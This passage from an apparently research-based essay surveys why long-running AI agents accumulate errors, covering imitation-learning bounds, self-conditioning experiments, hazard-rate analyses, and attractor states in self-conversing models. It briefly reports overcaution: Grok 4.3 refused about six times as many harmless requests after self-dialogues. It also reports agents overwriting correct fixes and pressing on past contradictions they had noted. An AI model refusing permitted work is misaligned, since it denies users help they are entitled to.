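How much a mistake costs depends on how hard it is to undo. Ross and colleagues define a number u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. They then prove that

extra cost ≤ uTe

Here e is the learner's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to. To see why the bound holds, we can start with a run in which the expert makes every decision, then hand the decisions to the learner one step at a time. Each handover adds at most u, and only when the learner and the expert would have acted differently.

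If the build agent mistypes a command, it loses one step. With an error rate of 0.001 over 200 steps, it loses an average of 0.2 steps per run to such mistakes. If it can also upgrade the wrong library, which takes 40 steps to undo, the bound rises to 8 steps. If it can delete the only copy of the source code at any moment, u can be as large as the whole run and the bound rises to 40 steps, the same as T²e. Because u is defined by the most damaging action available, one irreversible command is enough to remove the tighter guarantee for the whole task. Backups can lower u without changing the model.

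The guarantee has two weaknesses when we apply it to agents. It assumes that an expert takes over after the mistake, but the build agent has to recover on its own. It also requires the learner's error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, which we can't measure from expert demonstrations. Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger that collects the missing examples by asking the expert what to do in situations the learner has reached.

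### A task can get longer without getting harder to learn

For years, researchers took the quadratic bound to mean that demonstrations alone were a poor way to teach long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this was too pessimistic. They consider an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

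shortfall ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π| / δ) / N

The shortfall is how much less reward the learner earns, on average, than the expert. N is the number of complete demonstrations, R is the most total reward a run can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length of the task doesn't appear in the bound. With R = 1, a million policies and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 demonstrations keep the shortfall below 0.1, whether the task takes 20 steps or 2,000. These numbers are only an illustration, because neural networks can represent far more than a million policies.

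The result requires the learner to train with the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the expert's action, summed over all steps. Language models train with the same loss. This sum is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole trajectory, so minimising it fits complete trajectories. Earlier analyses used the share of wrong actions, which can be very low even when the learner makes one mistake in most runs.

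The set of policies the learner can choose from must also include the expert's, so that some setting of the learner's parameters would reproduce the expert exactly. This set must not grow with the length of the task. Language models meet the second requirement in one respect, because they use the same parameters for every token. A learner with a separate policy for each step would have more to learn in a longer task, so the formula would again depend on the task's length.

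Finally, the total reward must have a fixed limit, as it does when a working build earns 1 and a broken one earns 0. If every step can earn 1, then R equals T and the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to the number of steps.

The proof counts the runs in which the learner and expert disagree at least once. Both follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever is in control. This lets Foster and colleagues use the expert's runs, for which they have data, and avoid the extra factor of T in the older bound.

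This is consistent with the arithmetic at the start of the section. The chance of at least one disagreement in T steps is 1 − pᵀ, which approaches certainty as T grows if p stays the same. But if the demonstrations are as long as the task, p rises with T. A set of 1,400 demonstrations with 2,000 steps each contains a hundred times as many examples as the same number with 20 steps, and the theorem implies that errors per step become correspondingly rarer. The e in LeCun's formula therefore depends on the data as well as the model's design. For the same reason, the theorem gives no guarantee for an agent that trained on 20-step repairs and then faces one of 200 steps.

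People rarely do a task the same way twice, so learning to imitate them takes more demonstrations. When the expert's choices vary, the shortfall in the general bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of demonstrations. Halving it therefore takes about four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for a consistent expert. The bound still doesn't depend on the task's length if total reward has a fixed limit. If every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length, though Foster and colleagues show that it grows only in proportion to the length when no single action changes the eventual outcome by much.

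Their experiments support the theory best outside language. They trained networks to copy an expert controlling a simulated walking figure and another playing the Atari game Beamrider, in runs of 50 to 500 steps. The networks did about as well in long runs as in short ones, and slightly better in the game. In a simple driving task, they did slightly worse as the route got longer.

The language test used sequences of brackets, in which "([)]" is invalid because the brackets close in the wrong order. A small network with the GPT-2 design learned to complete valid sequences, and a second network learned to copy it. The copy fell further behind as the sequences got longer. Foster and colleagues explain that longer sequences need a more complex policy, which is harder to learn. A rough measure of complexity, based on the size of the first network's weights, did grow with length. The explanation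 is plausible, but it limits what the theorem guarantees in practice, because a 200-step repair is probably more complicated than a 20-step repair, and the theorem allows performance to get worse in that case.

### Steering wheels and tokens

The favourable result also holds only if the learner can match the expert's actions exactly. A language model can choose the same token as the expert, but a network that steers a car will always be off by some fraction of a degree. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such small differences can grow exponentially with the number of steps. An error that grew by 10 percent at each step would be almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. Over those 100 steps, Ross and Bagnell's worst case multiplies the loss by 100.

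The exponential growth can happen even in a system where disturbances die out on their own. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two such systems that the learner cannot tell apart using the demonstrations. Each system has its own expert, whose corrections keep it stable but would destabilize the other. The learner could avoid this risk by doing nothing, but then it would not be imitating the expert. Any smooth and predictable policy it learns makes at least one of the two systems unstable. In a simulation of one of these hard cases, applying no control eventually worked better than any policy the networks had learned.

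There are ways to limit this compounding. In the simulation, learned policies did better when they chose four or eight actions at once and carried them out before looking again. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also help. But the paper proves that if disturbances in the system grow on their own, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case. For discrete actions such as tokens, earlier theory cited in the paper limits the growth to a polynomial in the number of steps T, such as T².

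### When the model cannot copy the expert

Language models don't have the problem of continuous actions, but the requirement that some setting of the model reproduces the expert probably still applies to them. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when no setting does. A network of limited size may be unable to represent everything people write on the internet. The expert may also have relied on information the learner doesn't get, like the player in the box game who knew where the prize was.

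Suppose the best available policy is very close to the expert, with a squared Hellinger distance of 0.0001 between their whole trajectories. Rohatgi and colleagues show that training on next-token prediction can miss this policy and settle on one whose distance is larger by a factor of about T, the number of tokens. Ignoring constants, that distance would be 0.01 for 100 tokens, 0.1 for 1,000 and 1 for 10,000, at which point the model's text might have little in common with the expert's. These are worst cases, and Rohatgi and colleagues don't measure how close real language models come to them.

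Changing the loss used for each token would not solve the problem. The paper proves that for any training method that adds up a separate loss for each token, the worst-case factor grows at least in proportion to T. The data contain enough information to do better, and the paper describes a method that keeps the factor constant at any length, but this method requires a kind of optimisation that is impractical for large models. Even for a simplified family of models, no efficient algorithm can remove almost all of the growth if a standard assumption from cryptography holds. For sequences that use only two distinct tokens, an algorithm can divide the factor by any fixed number by using more computation.

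### Which result fits a language-model agent?

The build agent matches the favourable case of Foster and colleagues in several ways. It chooses tokens, uses the same parameters throughout, and either fixes the build or doesn't, and its developers trained it with the logarithmic loss, at least until reinforcement learning. But the engineers it learned from used varied methods and knew things about their software that they never wrote down, and few of them recorded a 200-step repair from beginning to end. For an agent trained only by imitation, the results of Rohatgi and colleagues therefore fit best. They allow errors to grow with the length of the run, though not exponentially. The exponential result of Simchowitz and colleagues becomes relevant when a model controls a robot arm or a vehicle directly.

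Once reinforcement learning has trained the agent on its own runs, the bound with u fits it better, but only loosely, because no expert takes over after a mistake. How far the agent can run then depends on how hard its mistakes are to undo and how often it makes them when its context already contains earlier mistakes. The theorems don't give values for either quantity, so the strength of premise 3 depends on measurements of both.

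## Experiments on models that read their own mistakes

Researchers can test whether mistakes in the context cause more mistakes by putting some there on purpose and counting the mistakes the model makes afterward. This works best on a task that needs no planning, because a task like the build repair can fail for too many other reasons.

### A running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. If the first two words were "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct totals were 88 and 57. Each word determined the next step and the dictionary stayed in the context, so a failure couldn't come from a bad plan or missing knowledge.

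The models tested came from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and were told to answer without writing any reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant error rate would have to get at least 4.5 percent of its turns wrong to do that badly. Larger models got through more turns without a mistake than smaller ones, although most of the smaller ones had done just as well on the first turn.

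The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, but they had trouble keeping a running total while doing both.

Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately by whether the model had added the right number to its own previous total. A model whose total was already off by 10 still got credit if it added the next number correctly. This score fell as the runs went on. The cause could have been the growing length of the context or the mistakes accumulating in it.

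Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of a longer history from the effect of a model's own errors. They replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Every version of the history had the same number of turns, so length could not explain differences between them. With no errors in the history, the models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which means that length does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to err more often when its context contains its own errors.

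The larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but got worse as the share of errors in it rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from the ability to learn from examples in context. In Misra's work, GPT-3 learned a new query language from a few correct examples, and a model can learn to produce wrong totals in the same way. The example of the careless author in the section on self-induced shift is similar, because a good predictor will predict more sloppy work after sloppy work.

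### Thinking before answering

Reinforcement learning trains thinking models to write out their reasoning before each answer. When Sinha and colleagues switched thinking on in the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for a correct answer instead of the most likely continuation. Or the effect may arise because the software deletes the reasoning from the history after each turn, so the model works out each new turn independently. The reasoning that the researchers inspected did not refer back to earlier answers.

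If the second explanation is right, the result may not carry over to every task. In the experiment, all the words the model has received are still in its context, so it can add up the whole list again and ignore what it said before. The build agent can do the same only if its context still holds evidence about the real cause. If it never opened the log that names the faulty setting, or the harness removed that log to save space, the agent will start from the same wrong note when it reasons again.

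Two other remedies helped less. Gemma3 models asked to reason step by step still made more errors when Sinha and colleagues gave them histories with faulty reasoning and wrong totals. The researchers also told models to check the previous total before each new turn. This helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text filled its context and accuracy collapsed sooner than without the checks. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from checking and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while doing it.

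A sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context, worked better, and Gemma3-12B lasted longer with smaller windows. This approach suits the running sum because each new total depends only on the last total and the next word. But a build agent that could see only its last five steps would forget which fixes it had already tried.

Sinha and colleagues also had Gemma3-12B answer each turn several times and took the most common answer. They allowed the model about as many tokens as it would have used for step-by-step reasoning, but voting helped only slightly. Voting can cancel out random slips but can't do much about a bias that all the answers share, and these answers all came from the same context.

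In a separate test, the models received many words at once and had to report only the final total. In 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering without any reasoning, could not add more than six. The ranking is now out of date, but the gap between the models that reasoned and those that didn't shows how much a model gains from writing down intermediate results, and in that sense its own text also makes long tasks possible.

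The running sum is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20 percent of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33 percent on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48 percent on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. These estimates are rough because an agent that repeats a mistake may be copying its own history, or it may never have known how to do the task.

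### Mistakes that persist

An error can spoil later work even if the model's error rate never rises. Serval (2026) shows this in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* with a ledger of 400 records. The model receives one record at a time, each containing a short code and two numbers. It has to number the record, copy the code, add the two numbers, and report any code that has appeared before. Its answers stay in the context. Serval tested Qwen3-8B with thinking switched off and scored each part of the task separately.

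In 20 runs totaling 8,000 steps, the model never miscounted the records. It made copying and adding errors in roughly 0.4 to 0.5 percent of steps throughout, although the data are also consistent with a doubling of this rate. It got worse at spotting duplicates, with the chance of a first such error rising from 0.2 percent per step in the first half of a run to 1.1 percent in the second.

The model missed repeats of codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier about as often late in a run as early on. The extra errors came from codes last seen at least 150 steps before, and from new codes that it wrongly reported as repeats. To test whether self-conditioning was responsible, Serval recounted the errors, counting each run only through its first mistake of any kind so that every counted step had an error-free history. Duplicate errors still became more frequent, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Eight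 errors are weak evidence, but they suggest that mistakes in the context were not the only cause.

Serval then had the software add 10 to the number in the model's latest answer around step 100 and let the run continue. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong number 20 steps later. When each new message also stated the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it, usually after one step.

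A model in this position adds 1 correctly every time, so it makes no new mistakes by the turn-by-turn score that Sinha and colleagues used, even though every line it writes is wrong. The build agent's note about the library can cause the same problem. Each command after step 12 may follow sensibly from the note, but the repair still fails.

The counter was also fragile. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text in front of each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, and 63 percent of its lines had the wrong number. The same text had little or no effect on its arithmetic. A list of the codes seen so far helped the model spot duplicates, but it also broke the counter in every run.

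A reminder of the correct count before each record kept the model from losing count. Over 200 steps with the irrelevant text, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder, in 19 with neutral text of the same length, and in none with the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was much less dependable. In eight of the 15 runs that received one, the model then counted correctly for at least five steps, but it lost count again in four of those eight.

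The reminders came from a program that had the right answer, which a harness often lacks. The build agent's harness can't identify the faulty setting, but at every step it can restate that the last build failed and repeat the first error message. Serval's results come from one small model and a very easy counter, so they don't show how much such reminders would help an agent on a real repair.

### Wrong turns in conversation

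People who use chatbots often explain what they want bit by bit. Laban and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated such conversations with 15 models and six types of task, and compared them with runs in which the model received complete instructions at once. Performance was lower in the conversations, by 39 percent on average according to the abstract and 35 percent according to a figure caption. The models often guessed at missing details, produced a full answer too early and then relied on it too heavily, and they did not recover after they had gone wrong.

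Laban and colleagues measure a model's performance in its best conversations and the gap between its best and worst ones separately. Performance in the best conversations fell somewhat, while the gap grew a lot. So the models could often still do the task, but their success depended much more on how a particular conversation went.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that the drop occurs but disagree about its cause. They argue that the models are capable enough and that the drop comes from a mismatch between what the user means and how the model interprets it. They also report a method that reduces the drop considerably. Both groups may be right, since a misunderstanding can start the drop and the model's reliance on its own early answer can prolong it.

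The build agent has no user to misunderstand after the first message, but it still receives information piece by piece and commits to a diagnosis early. Whether it recovers may depend on how specific the later evidence is. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), a paper on repairing failed conversations, cites research in which models had trouble correcting themselves without outside feedback but could often fix an error once shown where it was. A log that points to line 14 of the build script is much more helpful than one that only reports another failed build.

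### Does the risk of failure rise during a run?

If errors generally led to more errors, an agent's risk of failure should rise as it works. In survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, this risk is called the hazard rate. It is the chance that something that has not failed yet will fail in the next moment.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to results from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR gives agents tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning, and rates each task by how long a skilled person needs for it. Ord found that a constant hazard rate fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. An agent then has a half-life h, and its chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes is

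success = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula pⁿ from the previous section with minutes of human work in place of steps. It implies that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and that an agent's horizon at 80 percent success is 0.32 times its horizon at 50 percent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considers close enough given the noise in the data. He took the fit as a hint that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing one means failing the whole task, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

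People's results did not fit a constant hazard rate. They completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would have completed 0.4 percent of 12-hour tasks (Ord's text gives 6.25 percent, which is the value for 6 hours), but they completed more than 20 percent. People may be better than models at repairing their mistakes. Ord notes that the average could also mislead, because it mixes people of different ability.

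In February 2026, Ord changed his mind about the agents too. Gus Hamilton had fitted the same kind of data with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter:

success = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the time scale and k the shape. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls during a task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k for the best models were between 0.6 and 0.9. With k = 0.7, an agent completes 16 percent of tasks four times as long as its 50 percent horizon, where a constant rate predicts 6 percent. On tasks a quarter as long as that horizon, it completes 77 percent, where a constant rate predicts 84 percent. Ord concluded that the hazard rate of AI agents declines as a task goes on, which would count against premise 3.

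*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve cannot support this conclusion. METR's long tasks are different tasks from its short ones, so the curve doesn't follow the risk within any single task. As in the earlier mix of easier and harder tasks, the long tasks an agent completes will mostly be easy ones, so the average hazard rate will seem to fall, and it can do so even if the risk within every task is rising.

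Repeated attempts at the same task can help. Suppose an agent completes a task of length t with probability exp(−Z·tᵏ), where Z stands for how difficult that particular task is. Two independent attempts both succeed with the square of this probability:

exp(−2Z·tᵏ) = exp(−Z·(2^(1/k)·t)ᵏ)

The right-hand side is the chance of a single success on an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. If the hazard rate is constant (k = 1), two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task. If k is 2, they are as likely as one success on a task of about 85 minutes. Comparing how often agents succeed once and twice gives an estimate of k that doesn't depend on how Z varies between tasks.

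In Zhao's analysis of METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard rate. In the older of two data releases, the estimates for all five leading models suggested a rising rate. In the newer release, three of the five leading models with suitable data showed a rise, but none of ten models did when Zhao used only tasks with a measured human completion time.

Even a k above 1 would not prove that an agent's earlier errors cause later ones, because a two-hour task may be more than twice as hard for an agent as a one-hour task. The method also assumes that repeated attempts are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and neither assumption can be confirmed from METR's data. Zhao is the paper's only author and relied on AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code, so the result needs an independent check. A better experiment would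 cut the same task to several lengths and run each version many times.

Zhao also cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that repeated attempts at a METR task all had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases, compared with the about 60 percent they would expect if the attempts were independent. The outcome therefore depends more on which task the agent gets, and less on chance slips along the way, than the half-life model implies.

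### Runs that derail

An average success rate can hide very different kinds of failure. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. A run can exceed 20 million tokens. According to the survey, capable models usually make a profit, but each of them occasionally derails into a "meltdown" loop from which it seldom recovers. These derailments are not clearly linked to the context window filling up.

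Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that errors do not simply compound at a constant, independent rate. But a constant, independent error rate would also produce a mixture of good and ruined runs if every error were fatal, since the smooth curve appears only in the average over many runs. Vending-Bench also shows that recovery is rare after a derailment, and that an overfull context is probably not the main cause. In the two-state model from the previous section, r would be close to zero once a run has gone badly wrong.

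If derailment gave some warning, a harness could stop the run in time. *Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) looked for one such warning in coding agents. The paper calls a run strained when the agent writes that something is wrong and then carries on without resolving it. In one task, the agent had to reconstruct a causal diagram in which nothing may cause the variable U. Its analysis produced two arrows pointing to U. The agent noted the contradiction, reversed the arrows without asking why they had appeared, and failed the task.

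Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for this pattern in 44 runs by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Fifteen of the 16 runs it flagged had failed, compared with 13 of the other 28. In 43 runs by Gemma4-31B, 75 percent of the flagged runs had failed, compared with 55 percent of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Counting words such as "but", "wait" and "contradicts" worked nearly as well. Of the 16 Qwen runs with the most such words, 14 had failed.

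Chen and colleagues cite this as evidence that runs show signs of trouble before they fail. But in the failed Qwen runs that had a flag, the first flag typically appeared 84 percent of the way through, with about nine reasoning steps left. By then the agent may already have done the damage. The study shows that an agent can notice a problem, write it down and still not act on it, but it doesn't show that one mistake caused the next, because a hard task could produce both the contradictions and the failure.

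Agents can also lose work that was already correct. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 16,758 runs by coding agents, many of them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. With two of the three harnesses, the more capable models had edited the correct functions in 60 to 69 percent of their failures but still produced a faulty fix.

Kim and colleagues then sorted 914 failures of this type. In 29 percent, the agent had edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits survived. In another 11 percent, it had written something close to the known solution and then overwritten or damaged it. Five runs had contained the exact known solution at some point, and when the researchers restored those versions, all five passed the tests.

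Self-conditioning doesn't easily explain those five runs, because the agent's latest work was correct before the agent ruined it. A lack of ability doesn't explain them either. The agent apparently could not tell that it had finished, and every further step gave it another chance to break something. But these are only five cases out of 914, and the larger categories are less informative about why the agent changed course, since they are based on how much its text overlapped with the known solution.

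### Which models the premises describe

Premise 3 describes models that answer without thinking first, including the largest that Sinha and colleagues tested in 2025, but not the Qwen3 thinking models on the running sum. Their success has a limit, because a wrong total changes only the text. A thinking model may stop copying its mistakes, but any effects outside the text remain. For example, the two components that the build agent broke by upgrading the wrong library stay broken however clearly it thinks at its next step.

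These direct tests of self-conditioning used models from 2025. The evidence from newer models, such as Qwen3.5, comes from whole runs in which nobody controlled the errors, so we can't use it to determine how much an earlier mistake contributed to a later one. We also can't tell from METR's results whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls as it works.

The running-sum results support premise 2 less than they seem to. None of these experiments measured how far a context was from the training data. A long list of wrong totals may be a familiar kind of text, and a model that writes another wrong total may be predicting that text well. Serval's irrelevant blocks are closer to a test of unfamiliar contexts. They disrupted a counter that had worked for 8,000 steps but barely affected the arithmetic beside it. An agent in an unfamiliar context may therefore do most of its work as well as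 before but lose track of its place.

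## What happens when a model's outputs are its only inputs

If the build agent ran no more commands after step 12, it would read only its own notes. Nothing could contradict the note about the library, and every later note would build on the earlier ones. Agents seldom work like this for long, but researchers have put models in such closed loops to see where they end up. A run could keep moving away from its starting point, level off at some distance, or settle into a fixed pattern.

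### A simple model of drift

Let d(t) be the distance at step t between a run and where it should be. We could measure it as the divergence between the model's probabilities and those of a reliable reference. Suppose each step keeps a fraction a of the existing distance and adds a new amount b:

d(t+1) = a·d(t) + b

If a is below 1, some of the old error fades at every step. The distance levels off when the amount that fades equals the amount that each step adds, which happens at

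d = b / (1 − a)

The table shows runs that start at a distance of zero with b = 0.1.

| a | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 3.95 | 6.34 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | none |
| 1.1 | 1.59 | 116 | 13,780 | none |

The distance grows steadily if a is 1 and exponentially if a is above 1. A run that levels off can still end up too far away to be useful, since the final level is ten times higher with a = 0.99 than with a = 0.9. These cases are also hard to tell apart in short experiments. After 10 steps, the runs with a = 0.99 and a = 1 are almost equally far away, although only the run with a = 0.99 will level off.

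### Drift over ten turns

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) argues that drift in long conversations levels off. The paper compares Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2-7B with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which also received the original goal. Each tested model and GPT-4.1 read the same conversation, and the paper measures the divergence between their next-token probabilities.

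In one task, the models had to rewrite a passage over eight turns as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and in 100 to 200 words. Each turn added a request that worked against these requirements, such as including a personal anecdote. In the other task, the models played customers with a fixed goal in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

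The divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing. On τ-bench, it averaged 5.8 for the smaller Llama model, 6.8 for Qwen and 6.9 for the larger Llama model. Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered these averages by 6 to 12 percent and raised an AI judge's scores from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. In another table in the paper, the smaller Llama model's divergence is 0.42 without reminders and 0.29 with them, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

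Dongre and colleagues also estimated the level at which the divergence would settle by fitting a line to its changes from turn to turn. Reminders lowered this level from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama model but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one. The researchers interpreted the fits as evidence of a restoring force that pulls a model back when it strays.

The fits don't support that reading well. In the notation above, the larger Llama model without reminders has a = −0.05 and b = 15.5. With a so close to zero, the fit predicts a divergence of about 15 on the next turn, whatever the current value is. Independent random numbers scattered around 15 would give the same fit. For the smaller model with reminders, a is −1.44, which taken literally means that the divergence would swing around its supposed resting point by a larger amount each turn. The experiment does show that drift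 did not build up over eight to ten turns, but these were not fully closed loops, since every turn brought a new instruction or a reply from the shop.

### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

If you type any number into a calculator set to radians and keep pressing the cosine key, the display settles at about 0.739. That number is an attractor, a state or pattern toward which a repeated process tends from many starting points. The starting points that lead to an attractor are its basin. An attractor can also be a cycle, where the process keeps repeating the same few states.

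*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. It used 1,000 English sentences and models that included GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A long sentence has an enormous number of possible paraphrases, but the models soon alternated between two similar groups of them. In one example, the US Senate filibuster was a "safeguard" against "dominating" the minority in one round, a "protection" against "overpowering" it in the next, and then a "safeguard" again.

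To measure this, the researchers scored how similar each paraphrase was to the one two rounds earlier, with 1 meaning identical. Six of the models scored between 0.60 (Llama3-70B) and 0.86 (Qwen2.5-7B). An ordinary paraphrase would score only 0.32 against its source.

A model that repeatedly paraphrases its own output can end up alternating between two versions, probably because paraphrasing can be reversed. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is also a good paraphrase of B. When the model has to change its most likely wording, it produces the second most likely, and in the next round the most likely wording is available again. Repeatedly polishing a text, or translating it into another language and back, produced similar cycles. When the model was also given the previous version and had to avoid it, the cycle had three steps instead of two.

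The cycles were hard to break. They persisted when Wang and colleagues switched at random between four prompts or rotated the work among four models. Sampling tokens more randomly made the paraphrases more varied, but the cycle remained until the text became nonsense. Replacing 5 percent of the words with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

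The cycles come partly from the design of the experiment. In each round the model wrote ten paraphrases and the software kept the most probable one, which favours the model's usual wording. Choosing one of the ten at random weakened the cycles with little loss of meaning.

### Pictures and captions

A loop can also run between two kinds of model. One model describes a picture, another draws a new picture from the description, and the first then describes the new picture. Any detail the description leaves out is lost unless the drawing model happens to add it back. More generally, when each round's only input is the previous round's output, the amount of information about the original cannot increase.

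*Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) ran such loops on photographs of people, elephants, toilets, trains, apples and fire hydrants. From the tenth generation on, fewer than 40 percent of the pictures in the toilet series contained a toilet, and hydrants became rarer in a similar way. Yet the toilet series was the most stable of the six by the study's similarity measures, perhaps because a bathroom without a toilet still looks like a bathroom. A loop can therefore score as stable even when the main subject disappears from many of its pictures.

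The outputs of such loops can stabilize quickly. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), the similarity between consecutive pictures was generally above 0.75 from the second round onward. This doesn't rule out slow drift, because consecutive pictures would also be similar if each changed slightly in the same direction.

### Models in conversation with themselves

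Two copies of a model that talk to each other form a closed loop with a longer memory, because the whole conversation stays in the context. Anthropic described the best-known case in its May 2025 system card, a report on the behaviour and risks of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, copies of Claude Opus 4 with no task tended to move from questions about their own nature to spiritual themes, and sometimes to lines of little more than symbols. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and wrote that it had not trained the model to do this.

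Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the bliss attractor to having an AI copy a picture over and over, which tends to produce a caricature. On this account, each copy of Claude returns a slightly stronger version of what it just read. In the linear model, b would be small but a would be close to 1, so little of the change would fade.

According to the part of the system card reprinted in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out*, models that could end the conversation did so after about seven turns, usually before any of this began. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other profusely before ending it.

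Later models tend towards other subjects. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a page of notes on the same kind of test, lists consciousness as the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4, in about 72 percent of conversations. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was performativity (roughly, whether the model means what it says or is putting on an act), at about 46 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 discussed the conversation itself in about half its runs. A new version of a model can have a different attractor, so developers can't assume that an old test still applies.

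*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) repeated the experiment with seven models from several developers. Each model held five conversations of 60 messages with a copy of itself, starting from "Hello!" with no task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual or symbolic phases in the first half of their conversations and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not reach them. The judge that assigned the phases was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the tested models.

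The researchers then placed the finished conversations before a set of dangerous requests. The models gave safe answers more often than without the conversations, although the gain was tiny for GPT-4.1 nano, and the Claude models were already nearly always safe. Talking about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash harder to misuse, so the spiritual content may not have been the cause. Grok 4.3 became safer but also refused about six times as many harmless requests. A conversation with no task can therefore change how a model handles the next task, sometimes for the better.

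The pattern also appears in conversations with a set subject. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar replies lie close together. Debates between copies of the same model began in roughly the same region for every model but ended in a different region for each. This also happened when neither side had to defend a position, and when the researchers repeated some of the debates.

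When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24 percent closer together than when each debated itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way toward its partners' usual endpoints, while Claude Haiku moved only about a quarter. Claude Haiku's partners also started commenting on the conversation, as Claude Haiku tends to do.

None of this looks like a run with *a* above 1. In Ko and Geiping's discussions without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level of support for a proposal and did not become steadily more extreme. But 20 turns is a short run, and replies can cluster in a region while still moving slowly. Ko and Geiping cite work by Tacheny in which the wording of the prompt strongly influenced whether a loop narrowed or kept exploring.

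### Why low surprise proves little

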